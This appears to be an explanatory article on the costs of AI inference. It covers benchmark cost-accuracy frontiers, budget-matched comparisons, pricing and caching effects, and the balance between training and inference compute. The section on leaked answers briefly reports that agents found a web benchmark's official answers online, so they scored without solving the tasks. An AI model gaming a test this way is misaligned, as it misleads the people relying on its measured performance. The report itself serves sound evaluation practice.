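Mixing two methods can rule out a few more methods. Sending half the tasks to the 1-cent method and half to the 10-cent method costs 5.5 cents per task and gets 55% right. A third method that costs the same but gets only 50% right is not worth using, even though neither of the other two beats it on both cost and accuracy. This is why Kapoor and colleagues draw straight lines between the best points on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

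The leaderboard compares nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and only one benchmark had its most expensive run on the frontier. Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven. But a very cheap model can be on the frontier with poor accuracy, because few others cost less. Choosing among the models on the frontier requires an estimate of what errors cost.

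The frontier also depends on whether usage is measured in dollars or tokens. Of the eight benchmarks Claude Opus 4.1 was tested on, it was on the frontier for one when Kapoor and colleagues measured dollars and for three when they counted tokens. The model used tokens fairly efficiently, but its price per token was high.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that an agent's scaffold, meaning its prompts, tools and control software, could change the bill a great deal. On the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, one scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171 and another with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, with only two percentage points between their scores. The two runs used different models as well, so the scaffold may account for only part of the difference. More reasoning failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. (The paper's abstract describes this as lower accuracy, but the 21 include ties.)

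### Comparing methods at equal budgets

A single point on the chart can be misleading because most methods can use more or less computation, for example with a different number of samples or effort setting. If checking answers is free and always accurate, making up to 11 independent attempts with the 1-cent method, and stopping at the first correct answer, succeeds 91% of the time and costs 4.6 cents on average. That is cheaper and more accurate than one attempt with the 10-cent method. A fair comparison therefore requires plotting each method's accuracy over a range of budgets and comparing the whole curves.

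Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reasoning in Token Economies* that many published reasoning methods owed their gains mainly to extra computation. They tested several methods on 100 questions from each of five datasets, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each method was allowed about 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. A debate among six copies of a model over three rounds took 18 calls, and ten attempts with Reflexion took 19. At equal budgets, a majority vote generally beat both, except on HotpotQA, where it did about as well.

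In the first round of a debate, the six copies of the model answer independently, as in a vote. In later rounds they read one another's answers, and Wang and colleagues found that the answers became less varied while accuracy rose more slowly. This helps explain why debate lost to voting. Tree of Thoughts did beat voting on the Game of 24, but only with GPT-4, and it lost with the weaker GPT-3.5.

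The tree search also shows why the cost of the last few percentage points matters. It solved 72 of 100 games for $33.53 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, and 76 for $159.87 with GPT-4. The average cost per solved game rose from 47 cents to $2.10, but each of the four additional solved games cost about $32. With only 100 games, the difference of four could also be chance.

Wang and colleagues recommend total tokens as the best single measure of budget because it reflects both price and waiting time. It reflects them only roughly, because output tokens cost eight times as much as input tokens for GPT-5 and five times as much for Claude Opus 4.1, and tokens generated in parallel take much less time than the same number generated in sequence. Counting every token equally therefore exaggerates the price of methods whose tokens are mostly reread input, such as debate. But voting also did better when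 Wang and colleagues counted model calls instead, so their main result does not depend on measuring budget in tokens.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made a similar case about coding agents in *AI Agents That Matter*. They ran three published agents, including Reflexion and LATS, five times each on the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval. For comparison, they called a model up to five times on each task until its program passed the example tests, increasing the randomness with each call. This method's accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Reflexion cost over 50% more than this method, and LATS over 50 times more. HumanEval's tasks are short and come with tests, and the researchers accept that planning and reflection may help more on harder programming work.

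The cost of designing a method also matters when a system handles few tasks. Kapoor and colleagues used a search program to find shorter prompts for retrieving documents for HotpotQA. These cut running costs by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, with similar accuracy. The savings had paid for the search after 1,350 tasks.

### What to record

A fair benchmark gives every method the same tasks, tools and limits, and counts everything a customer would pay for. Suppose a system samples four answers to a 1,000-token prompt and uses a second model call to score each one. Every answer has 2,700 tokens of hidden reasoning and 300 visible tokens. At GPT-5's prices on 24 September 2025, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the bill would be:

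| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, read four times | 4,000 | 0.50 cents |
| Hidden reasoning | 10,800 | 10.80 cents |
| Visible answers | 1,200 | 1.20 cents |
| Verifier's input | 5,200 | 0.65 cents |
| Verifier's output | 2,000 | 2.00 cents |
| Total | 23,200 | 15.15 cents |

Counting only the prompt and the final answer shown to the user would put the cost at 0.4 cents. The total should also include the verifier, because the method can't work without it, but not the grading of the benchmark, which a real user wouldn't pay for.

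Comparisons also need a consistent rule for failed and interrupted attempts. Artificial Analysis retries a request up to 30 times if the provider's service fails, and withholds results affected by persistent failures, so its scores measure what the model can do when the service works. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts any task that a model fails to finish as wrong, so its scores are closer to what a customer would get.

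Breaking down cost by stage can reveal spending that has little to do with reasoning. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the other $975 went on repeatedly checking, over ten days, whether Apple had approved it. Better control software could avoid much of that expense without changing the model.

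### Latency and uncertainty

A benchmark should give the median wait and a slow-end figure, such as the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish. If 90 requests take 5 seconds and 10 take 200, the mean is 24.5 seconds, which is far from what any user waits. The median of 5 seconds and the 95th percentile of 200 describe the service better. A slow-end figure needs many requests, since with 40, only two lie above the 95th percentile. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami give only mean times for their agents, but recommend also reporting how often tools time out.

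A benchmark should also report the time to a complete response, not only to the first token. AI Engineer (2025), summarizing a talk about Artificial Analysis' tests, gives a median of 4.7 seconds for GPT-4.1 and over 40 seconds for the reasoning model o4-mini at high effort. For longer tasks, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* estimates the time by dividing output tokens by output speed, which can miss time spent waiting for tools. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard omits latency figures because running hundreds of tasks at once triggered providers' rate limits and caused delays that an ordinary user would not see.

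Small test sets make cost per solved task uncertain. If the 1-cent method solves 20 of 100 tasks, the 95% margin on its success rate is about 8 percentage points either way, so its true cost per success could be between 3.6 and 8.2 cents. Testing both methods on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because hard tasks affect both.

Erol and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their results by bootstrapping, or randomly resampling their recorded attempts, 10,000 times. They conclude that the rankings mostly hold. But for Llama-3.1-405B on GPQA Diamond, the original estimate of $10.43 falls below its own 95% interval of $12.69 to $16.77, probably because some problems had only one successful attempt. If a resample omits that attempt, the problem is counted at the expert's cost, whereas a problem with no successful attempts can never gain one. The low original estimate therefore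 probably depends on a few lucky answers.

### Changing prices, different tokenizers and caches

A price change can alter the ranking even if the models stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. The same cut would reduce the 10-cent method to 2 cents, or 2.2 cents per success, less than half the originally cheaper method's 5 cents. Dollar figures should therefore be dated, and *AI Agents That Matter* recommends publishing token counts alongside them so readers can recalculate the cost.

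A model may have no price before its release, so its cost has to be estimated. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of o3 scored 76% on an earlier set of ARC puzzles at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize first put the more expensive setting at about $3,000 per task, then at possibly $30,000, based on the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. ARC Prize now uses public retail prices, tests models at several reasoning levels, and publishes the cost, duration and score of its public tests. Its leaderboard marks provisional prices.

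Researchers who want to know why one model is better than another may prefer to measure cost in computation, which does not change with the market. But computation can be a poor guide to the price a buyer pays. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, as for Llama 2 13B, although the two use about the same number of parameters per token.

Token prices are also hard to compare because models divide text differently. A model priced at $9 per million tokens that uses 1,200 tokens for a passage costs more than one priced at $10 that uses 1,000. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* therefore gives speeds in a standard token, but prices usually refer to each model's own tokens. Cost per task avoids this problem, and the company now publishes it for every model. But its Intelligence Index combines success rates with ratings from head-to-head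 comparisons, so dividing the cost by the index score does not give a cost per solved task.

Caching can make a method look cheaper in a test than it would be in use. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives a model the whole book and then asks all the questions at once. In this format, a system that retrieves only the relevant passages costs half as much as a long-context model that reads the whole novel. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that retrieval would cost less than a twentieth as much if users asked their questions one at a time and the long-context model had to process the book again for each. A cache would narrow the gap, but only if the next question came before the cache expired. To reduce such distortions, Artificial Analysis estimates costs from typical cache use in live measurements instead of the cache use in a single benchmark run.

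### Leaked answers

If a benchmark's answers leak into training data, or an agent finds them online, the agent can score well without solving the tasks. This can distort the measured cost as well as the accuracy, because looking up an answer may take far fewer tokens than working it out. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in the leaderboard's logs where agents had found the official answers to one web benchmark online. They also excluded a customer service agent because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark it was being tested on.

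Hidden test questions reduce the problem. *AI Agents That Matter* examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that seven had no hidden set and no stated plan to add one. ARC Prize keeps its main test questions private, turns off web search and requires providers not to retain the questions. Since the questions still pass through outside companies' systems, it also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize verifies outside submissions only if their public and hidden scores are within three percentage points of each other. A high score on public tasks is weak evidence without such a check. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3 for $2,986, but ARC Prize does not verify the leaderboard's entries by default.

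### The cost of running benchmarks

Testing reasoning models is expensive because they generate so many tokens. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 running seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1, compared with $109 for GPT-4o. o1 generated eight times as many tokens and cost 25 times as much. The company spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or about $430 each, and $2,400 on more than 80 others, or about $30 each.

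The cost of running agent benchmarks varies even more. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the average ranged from $13 to over $450 per benchmark. Automated grading is often cheap by comparison. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), using a model as the judge cost at most a third of a cent per fact checked, while the whole evaluation cost $3,336.54.

High costs discourage repeat runs, which are needed to estimate uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues calculated in 2024 that one run of a coding agent on all of SWE-bench could cost over $8,000. When they reran published agent tests five times, many of the original scores were higher than all five of their results. ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000 and reports results from a single run.

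Detecting small improvements costs still more. A tester needs about 3,200 independent tasks for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% at the usual 5% significance level. At $4 per task, that is nearly $13,000 per method. Using the same tasks for both methods can reduce the number required, but a tester with only 100 tasks is still likely to miss such a gain.

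Spending limits also leave gaps in the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and ARC Prize shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. A public chart may therefore omit the most expensive methods, including some that are more accurate than anything shown. Contests with fixed limits have predictable costs, but they show only what entrants can achieve within the limit, not how much more accurate they would be with a larger budget. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 entries in that year's competition, which ran under strict computing limits, scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

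## Trading training compute against inference compute

A developer can often reach the same quality by using more compute either in training, which improves every later answer, or on each answer. *Train Once, Deploy Many*, from the research group Epoch AI, sorts the main techniques by which kind of compute they reduce. Distillation and training a small model for longer use more training compute to reduce inference compute, while repeated sampling, search and written reasoning do the reverse.

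### Training a smaller model for longer

The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A common rule of thumb from this work is that a given training budget yields the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter.

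That rule ignores the cost of using the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, held the loss fixed and minimised training and inference together, 6ND + 2N·D_inf, where D_inf is every token the model will read or write in its lifetime. In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data gives the same predicted loss and saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17%. Those figures imply roughly this split:

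| In units of 10²² FLOP | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Inference, 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.3 |

The smaller model takes 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more to train but uses 12 billion fewer FLOP per token at inference, so its total compute is lower after about 600 billion tokens.

The best model size shrinks as expected use grows. To match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model over 100 billion tokens of inference, Sardana and colleagues' formula gives a model with 6 billion parameters, trained on 1.18 times the data. To match a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens, it gives 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, cutting total compute by 28%.

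The case for small models is stronger in dollars than in FLOP when inference uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Sardana and colleagues assumed that training uses 50% of that capacity and generating text uses 1%. With 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model takes only 1.3% more FLOP than the design that minimizes FLOP, but costs 36% more than the design that minimizes dollars. The 1% figure suits a machine with few users, and a provider that fills its batches would get a result closer to the FLOP calculation. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) also found, in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, that models of the same size can differ 3.5-fold in latency, so parameter count is an imperfect guide to speed.

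More data can replace parameters only up to a point. With unlimited data, the scaling law's data term vanishes but A/N^α remains. Under the fitted exponents, a model with less than about a tenth of the parameters of a Chinchilla-style model can never match its loss, however long the smaller model trains. The practical limit may come sooner. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, the smallest of them on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that loss kept falling, but more slowly than a curve fitted to ordinary training runs would predict. Developers still go far past 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

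### Distillation

In distillation, a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. The student takes little compute to run, but the teacher adds to the compute needed for training. For example, training a 7-billion-parameter student takes about 42 billion FLOP per token, and having a 70-billion-parameter teacher process the same token takes another 140 billion. If the teacher has to process every token, training the student takes more than four times as much compute as it would without a teacher, not counting the teacher's own training.

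*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining if a teacher model already exists or will serve many students. This advantage holds only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. A developer that needs one student and has no teacher should train the small model directly. Distillation therefore suits a company that already has a large model and wants to sell cheaper versions of it.

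### Extra inference in place of a larger model

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested the opposite exchange by giving PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, extra inference compute on 500 problems from MATH and comparing it with a model about 14 times as large that answered once. The smaller model either revised its answers or searched over solution steps using a verifier. For each of five difficulty levels, the software used the settings that had worked best on other questions of that level.

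Both sides had the same total FLOP for pretraining and inference. Suppose the small model takes X FLOP to train and Y to answer all its questions once. A model M times as large, trained on the same data, takes M(X + Y). The small model can therefore multiply its inference by k, where X + kY = M(X + Y). If R is the number of inference tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens, then X/Y = 3/R, because training takes three times as much arithmetic per token, and

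k = M + 3(M − 1)/R.

With light use, the large amount of training compute saved by choosing the small model can go towards answering just a few questions. With heavy use, that saving is spread over many questions, so k falls towards M, which is 14 here.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*, the conference version of the paper, give the small model's accuracy relative to the large one's. These are the results for revisions:

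| R | Small model's inference multiplied by | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | +21.6% | +27.8% | +11.8% |
| 0.79 | 63 | +16.7% | +3.5% | −11.9% |
| 22 | 16 | +5.4% | −24.3% | −37.2% |

The small model outperformed the larger one on easy questions at every level of use, but on hard questions only at low use. The results with search were similar, and the worst was 52.9% below the larger model's. Extra inference barely helped on the very hardest questions.

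Several choices favoured the small model. Snell and colleagues left out the compute used to sort the questions by difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question, about eight times the largest inference budget in the table. They also left out the compute used to fine-tune the small model to revise and check its work. The large model had the same training data as the small one, which may not be the best use of 14 times the compute. It also answered each question only once. At R = 0.16, inference makes up about 5% of its total compute, so five answers per question would have raised that total by only about 20%. The results are therefore better evidence that the exchange gets worse with harder questions and heavier use than of the exact point where the small model stops outperforming the large one.

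Snell and colleagues also suggest distilling the results of extra inference back into the model. A developer could then search for good solutions once, instead of repeating the search every time a user asks a similar question.

### What newer work has found

Some later results favour small models even more strongly. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with well-chosen extra inference beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The best inference method depended on the model, the problem's difficulty and the reward model that scored the steps. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured time and energy on Nvidia's B200 chip, and found that eight attempts from coding models with 3 to 14 billion parameters can match or beat one attempt from a 32-billion-parameter model and cost less to serve.

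A developer that plans to sample a model repeatedly can also design the model for that purpose. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to 106 small models, with separate limits on training compute (6ND, for N parameters and D training tokens) and inference compute (2Nk, for k samples). Under these limits, halving the model's size allows twice as much training data and twice as many samples. The paper found that the best models were much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and were trained on far more data.

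On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while the best model that followed the Chinchilla rule, with 455 million parameters, scored 27.3%. At those budgets, the smaller model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 samples per question, while the larger had about 20 tokens per parameter and two samples. Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on three other tests. The best ratio of training data to parameters was somewhat lower after fine-tuning but still above the Chinchilla rule's, and the small models trained on extra data still scored higher on all three.

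However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The score was also coverage, so a system without a reliable verifier would benefit less from the 27 samples.

The cost formula also matters. Roberts and colleagues counted only the arithmetic done with the parameters. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added attention and the time spent reading the key-value cache. Small models have large caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 gigabytes of weights but needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, while Qwen3-32B, with over 50 times as many parameters, needs only 8 gigabytes of cache. A long chain of reasoning from the small model therefore saves much less than its parameter count suggests.

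After accounting for these demands, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that a user of the Qwen3 family should first move up to about 14 billion parameters before adding longer reasoning or more attempts. For another family, the threshold was 7 billion. This rule reduced the resources needed for the same accuracy on contest mathematics by up to a factor of three. The coding result in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* may differ because the answers were shorter, which would keep the caches small. Sadhukhan and colleagues also found that sparse attention, which reads only part of the cache, greatly reduces the resources needed for extra inference, so the threshold depends on the model's design. Their comparison leaves out the compute used to train the models.

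In the theoretical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra samples improve results more than extra training data when the task is easy enough and the reward model is good. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder, which is consistent with what Snell and colleagues found about difficulty.

### The argument for equal spending

If training and inference can replace each other, a developer should not let either one dominate the bill. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses this idea to argue that the two totals should be roughly equal. Suppose that quality is

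T^a · i^b,

where T is training compute, i is inference compute per answer, and a and b measure how much each improves quality. For n answers, the total cost is T + n·i.

If the developer raises T by a small amount, say 1%, it can lower i by about a/b percent without changing the quality. The cost of training then rises by 1% of T, and the cost of inference falls by a/b percent of n·i. At the cheapest split these two changes cancel out, because otherwise the developer could save money by moving compute from one side to the other. Therefore

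T/(n·i) = a/b.

The number of answers does not appear on the right-hand side, so training's share of the total is a/(a + b) whether the model answers a million questions or a trillion. If a and b are equal, that share is half.

Heavier use does raise the total compute a developer should spend. If a = b, a hundredfold rise in use justifies ten times as much training compute, which lets each answer use a tenth as much. Total inference compute then also rises tenfold, so it stays equal to training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. Raising training to 10 and cutting inference to 10 gives the same quality for 20 units instead of 101.

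The derivation also works in dollars. If a = b and a FLOP of inference costs five times as much as a FLOP of training, the developer should spend the same amount on each, which buys five times as many FLOP for training as for inference.

The values of a and b can be estimated from known exchanges. If multiplying training by x has the same effect as multiplying inference by y, then a/b = log y / log x. Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* estimated the largest useful exchange for several techniques, including tree search in the board game Hex:

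| Exchange | Factor in training | Factor in inference | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller language model for longer | 16 | 5 | 37% |
| Tree search in Hex, weak play | 10 | 40 | 62% |
| Tree search in Hex, strong play | 40 | 13 | 41% |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checks | 10 | 28 | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 67% |

None of these exchanges would justify a very unequal split between training and inference compute. The ratio a/b would have to be above 10 or below 0.1 for one to be ten times the other.

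### Where the argument breaks down

The formula assumes that a developer can keep exchanging training for inference at the same rate, but all the exchanges in the table have limits, such as the minimum model size in the Chinchilla formula. Once a developer has made the model as small as it can and removed all unnecessary reasoning, i can't fall further. If use then grows tenfold, inference compute grows tenfold, and more training can't reduce it. Epoch AI considers this the most likely way for its conclusion to be wrong.

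The exponents can also change before a limit is reached. In Hex, the implied training share falls from 62% to 41% as play improves, and near perfect play the trade-off disappears. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model with a perfect verifier. The failure rate after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−β), and β grows with training data until it reaches a maximum set by the difficulty of the questions. A developer should therefore train until β is close to its maximum, then use additional compute for more attempts. Epoch AI points out that its formula needs only the exponents near the developer's actual choice, so it can still give the best split there. But heavier use may move the developer to a point with different exponents, so the split can depend on n.

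Another assumption is that the developer knows n before training. Suppose that a = b and the developer plans to use 10 units of compute for training and 10 for inference, but use turns out to be four times the forecast. Inference then takes 40 units, or 80% of the total of 50. A model with more training would have needed only 40 units in total. If use is a hundred times the forecast, inference makes up 99% of a total of 1,010 units, compared with a total of 200 for a model trained for that much use.

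Developers could plausibly underestimate demand, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A developer can train a more suitable model once it sees the demand, but has to pay to run the inefficient one until the replacement is ready. Overestimating demand also wastes money. In Sardana and colleagues' first example, if the 7-billion-parameter model handled only 200 billion tokens, its extra training would cost about three times what it saved.

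Developers also consider how long training takes. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI probably chose a smaller final training run for GPT-5 because scaling it up would have taken more time in a competitive market. Epoch AI also says that GPT-5's total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's. T could therefore mean either the compute for the final training run or all development compute. Even if a developer balances inference against the final run, total development compute could be much larger than either.

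With an open model, the developer pays for training while users or hosting companies pay for most of the inference. If the developer gives a dollar of users' costs only a fraction w of the weight of its own, it will choose

T/(n·i) = w·a/b.

With a = b and w = 0.1, training makes up only 9% of the combined cost. But the developer of an open model may care a lot about users' costs if it wants wide adoption, which could help explain why Meta trained Llama 3 8B for so long. Even with a closed model, the customer often chooses the effort setting, which partly determines i. The customer compares the benefit of more reasoning with the list price and has no reason to balance the total inference cost against the cost of training.

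The formula also fails for tasks that more inference can't solve. A model that never learned an obscure fact usually can't recover it by reasoning for longer, although it might find it with a search tool. For such a task b is zero, so the quality target alone determines how much training the developer needs. The developer still pays for a basic answer to each question, and that cost grows in proportion to n, so inference dominates the total under heavy use. If the necessary training costs 100 units and every million answers cost 1 unit, inference makes up 1% of the total after a million answers and 91% after a billion.

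## When inference costs overtake training costs

A developer can plan to spend equally on training and inference, but many writers expect inference to cost far more over a model's life. The usual argument has four premises:

1. A developer pays for training once.
2. The developer pays for inference every time someone uses the model.
3. People use the model a great deal.
4. Reasoning multiplies the cost of each use.

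If all four hold, inference eventually costs more than training. Aubrey, in *How the Economics of Inference Can Maximize AI Value*, a post on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, calls pretraining "essentially a one-time cost", while every prompt produces tokens that cost money. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) makes the same contrast for energy. A particular model gets that far only if its use passes the break-even volume, at which cumulative inference cost equals training cost. That volume can vary by a factor of thousands for a single model.

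### Estimates for whole companies and the industry

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* puts inference at 80% to 90% of all AI computing power. Nvidia gave the same range in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, as an estimate for machine learning in general. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) quoted it alongside Amazon's claim that inference made up 90% of machine-learning demand in the cloud. A review, *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), still cites the 2021 paper as evidence that most organisations spend more energy on inference than on training.

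Google's own measurements gave a lower figure. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, measured the company's machine-learning energy use for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. About 60% went to inference and 40% to training, including research and development. These measurements predate the mass use of language models. So do the comparisons of training and inference energy in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), which notes that inference's share is projected to grow. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and the power grid, says that inference still uses a minority of AI's computing energy but expects this to change.

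*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites one estimate that training took 40% of AI compute in 2024 and another that it took 90%. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things as training. The paper itself puts experiments and generating synthetic data under "inference and other", but another analyst might count them as training.

Annual shares also can't show whether a typical model breaks even. Suppose every model uses three times as much compute for inference as for training, with all the inference in the year after training, and each new model takes four times as much training compute as the last. Each year, the company uses 4 units of compute to train the next model for every 3 it uses to run the current one. Inference is then only 43% of the annual total, even though every model passes its break-even volume.

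### Break-even in operations

A dense model with N parameters takes 6ND FLOP to train on D tokens, and 2N FLOP for each token it processes afterwards. Inference therefore matches training after T tokens, where

2N·T = 6N·D, so T = 3D.

The number of parameters cancels out, so it doesn't affect when a model breaks even. A model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, both trained on 15 trillion tokens, break even after the same 45 trillion tokens of inference, even though the larger one took almost nine times as much compute to train. More training data delays break-even. If the 70-billion-parameter model had followed the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, it would have trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and would break even after 4.2 trillion.

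Training takes six operations per parameter for each token (the six in 6ND) and inference takes two, so a training token needs three times as much compute as an inference token. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) assumes a ratio of six, which would double these volumes. The paper also mentions the optimizer, which updates the parameters, but this runs once per batch of training tokens and adds little compute per token.

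If each answer takes k samples of L tokens, a model's inference compute equals its training compute after 3D/(kL) answers. The table applies this formula to the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, excluding prompt tokens. The last column uses the 2.5 billion queries a day that ChatGPT's users were sending by July 2025, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026).

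| Output per answer | Answers to break even | Time at 1 million a day | Time at 2.5 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 90 billion | 246 years | 36 days |
| 10,000 tokens | 4.5 billion | 12 years | 43 hours |
| Sixteen samples of 10,000 tokens | 281 million | 9 months | 2.7 hours |

A few very popular services are therefore used enough for inference to cost more than training, but many others are not. A million answers a day is heavy use for one company's internal assistant, but if the answers are short, their total cost will never come close to the cost of training the model.

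Long reasoning can bring break-even much closer, depending on how many answers use it. If one answer in ten takes 10,000 tokens and the rest take 500, the average is 1,450 tokens and break-even comes after 31 billion answers, about a third as many as if every answer took 500 tokens. Prompts also bring break-even closer. A 1,000-token prompt triples the tokens processed for a 500-token answer, unless the server has already cached the prompt.

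Inference can overtake training much sooner for small models because they take so little energy to train. In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) measured the energy use of four models from BLOOMz, a family of open language models. They estimated that inference would use as much energy as training and fine-tuning after about 205 million uses for the smallest model (560 million parameters) and 593 million for the largest (7 billion parameters). At a million uses a day, that would take about seven to twenty months.

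Developers rarely know in advance how many tokens a model will process. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) compares the lifetime costs of a smaller and a larger model by treating future use as random and calculating both the expected saving and the chance of breaking even. The expected saving can be large even when the chance of breaking even is small. Suppose a model trained on 15 trillion tokens is equally likely to process 1 trillion, 10 trillion or 1,000 trillion tokens over its life. It has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the break-even volume of 45 trillion, but its average use is 337 trillion, more than seven times that volume. Across many such models, inference would account for most of the total cost even though most of the models never broke even.

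### Break-even in chip time and money

The three-to-one ratio between training and inference applies to arithmetic per token. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) extends it to energy, on the grounds that training can't avoid the backward pass. This extension is reasonable when the chips process tokens in parallel, as they do in training and prefill. Decoding leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle, so each operation takes more chip time and energy. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) rejects the idea that three inference tokens cost as much as one training token. It points out that a developer can schedule training for hours when electricity is cheap, while users usually want their answers immediately.

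The earlier Llama 3 70B example shows how much this matters. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, training takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or $8.75 million at $2 an hour. Dividing this by the example's cost per answer, which includes a 1,000-token prompt, gives the following break-even volumes:

| Measure | 500-token answers | 10,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 30 billion | 3.7 billion |
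| Rental cost, 100 users sharing | 28 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Rental cost, one user at a time | 540 million | 27 million |

With short answers on a busy machine, the break-even volume in dollars is almost the same as in FLOP, because two-thirds of the tokens belong to the prompt and prefill uses the chips well. With long answers, it is less than a third as high. Serving one user at a time lowers it by a factor of about 55 for short answers and 135 for long ones, but no provider with heavy traffic would run its machines that way. Sardana and colleagues also note that a provider can convert a trained model to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which raises the break-even volume by making each operation cheaper at inference.

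DeepSeek has published enough figures to test the calculation on a real service. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at a rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* gives figures for one day in early 2025, when the company's models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. This took an average of 227 machines with eight H800s each, which cost $87,072 at the same rental rate.

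At that rate, spending on inference would match the cost of training after 64 days. Counting FLOPs instead gives 102 days, because inference would match the compute used in training after 44.4 trillion uncached tokens, and the service processed about 434 billion a day. Each of DeepSeek's machines generated about 14,800 tokens a second, so the chip time used for training could have produced 18.6 trillion tokens. Generating tokens therefore took about 2.4 times as much chip time per FLOP as training did. This is much smaller than the fiftyfold difference in utilisation that Sardana and colleagues assumed, presumably because DeepSeek kept its batches full.

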